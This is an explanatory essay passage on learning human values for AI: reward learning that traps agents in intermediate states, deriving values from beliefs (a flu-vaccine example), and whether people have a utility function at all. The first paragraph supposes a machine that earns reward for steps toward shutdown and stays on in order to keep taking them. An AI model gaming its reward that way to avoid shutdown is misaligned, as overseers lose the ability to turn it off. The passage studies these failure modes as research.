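In a 2018 experiment with the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that had learned its rewards from people had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Similarly, a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder keeps getting patients to resist their compulsions for a minute and never moves on to the longer periods that would cure them. A machine that people want to shut down could likewise earn reward for steps towards shutdown, and stay on so that it can keep taking them.

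The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever people can rarely revisit the best states but can easily remain in unpleasant ones that lead to them. They note that some such mistakes are harmless, since a machine can safely maximise an action's *advantage* (how much worse it is than the best available action). But experiments with approximate versions of the advantage went badly.

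### Inferring values from other values

Marklund and colleagues' example is a reason to record why people want things. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that this would also help predict values that people have never had a chance to show. Almost nobody has shown that they don't want to find a scorpion in their bedroom, but anyone can predict it from people's concern for their health. More capable machines will need many such predictions, because they can bring about situations that nobody has experienced.

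In this account, the value of an outcome is what it is worth in itself plus the difference that the person believes it makes to other things she values:

V(outcome) = intrinsic value + Σ impact on other valued outcomes

Suppose Miriam rates having flu at −100 and believes a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth 15 to her, even if it has no value in itself. If she learns the vaccine doesn't work this year, that value drops to zero. A machine that had recorded only that she values being vaccinated at 15 would keep booking vaccinations for her.

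A value learner built this way would have hypotheses about a person's basic values and beliefs, and would calculate the person's other values from them. It could make good predictions from little data, and it would be less likely to mistake a means for an end. But the approach assumes that people pursue their basic values fairly sensibly, which is a normative assumption. An anti-rational Miriam who wanted to catch flu would have the same vaccination record as a rational Miriam who wanted to avoid it. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a machine should do when a value depends on a false belief, as when someone wants to smoke only because they think it is harmless.

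### Whether there is a utility function to learn

All these proposals assume that people have a reward or utility function, even if nobody can find it. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) denies this, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. But under any utility function, either two outcomes are equally good or one is better. If Berlin is right, the true utility function that an assistance game tries to estimate does not exist.

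Some people can't decide between a career in music and one in law. If the two were exactly equal in value to them, an extra £100 a year from the law firm would make them choose law. For many it wouldn't, so no pair of numbers can represent how they value the two careers.

If a person has no utility function, a value learner that considers only utility functions would have a misspecified hypothesis space, and widening its prior over those functions wouldn't help. As Spizzirri puts it, an assistance game can represent uncertainty about *which* utility function someone has, but not about whether she has one.

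A machine could instead represent a person's values by a set of utility functions and call one option better than another only when every function ranks it higher. Spizzirri objects that the machine must still act, so it has to weight the values, choose arbitrarily or ask a human every time. This seems too strong. If neither of two careers is better for someone, a machine that picks one at random doesn't override any of her preferences, and it could save its questions for important choices. The more serious problem is that the functions may seldom all favor the same option, which would leave the machine with little guidance.

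*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a similar case, in which two options are too close in value for the human to tell apart. Her payoff then becomes a set of numbers, with a small penalty. As with noisy choices, a machine that is certain of her utilities has no reason to ask her. But the model still gives each option an exact utility that she can't perceive, so it describes the limits of her perception more than Berlin's plural values.

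Spizzirri wants machines whose values keep developing through their dealings with people, and accepts that nobody knows whether this is possible. Designers could take the objection seriously without going that far. They could have the machine consider hypotheses in which a person has no single scale of values and, as Benavoli and colleagues recommend, let people decline to choose. But if someone's choices then changed from day to day, the machine couldn't tell from those choices whether she was applying one scale badly or had no such scale and was making no mistake. The designers would again have to assume what counts as a mistake.
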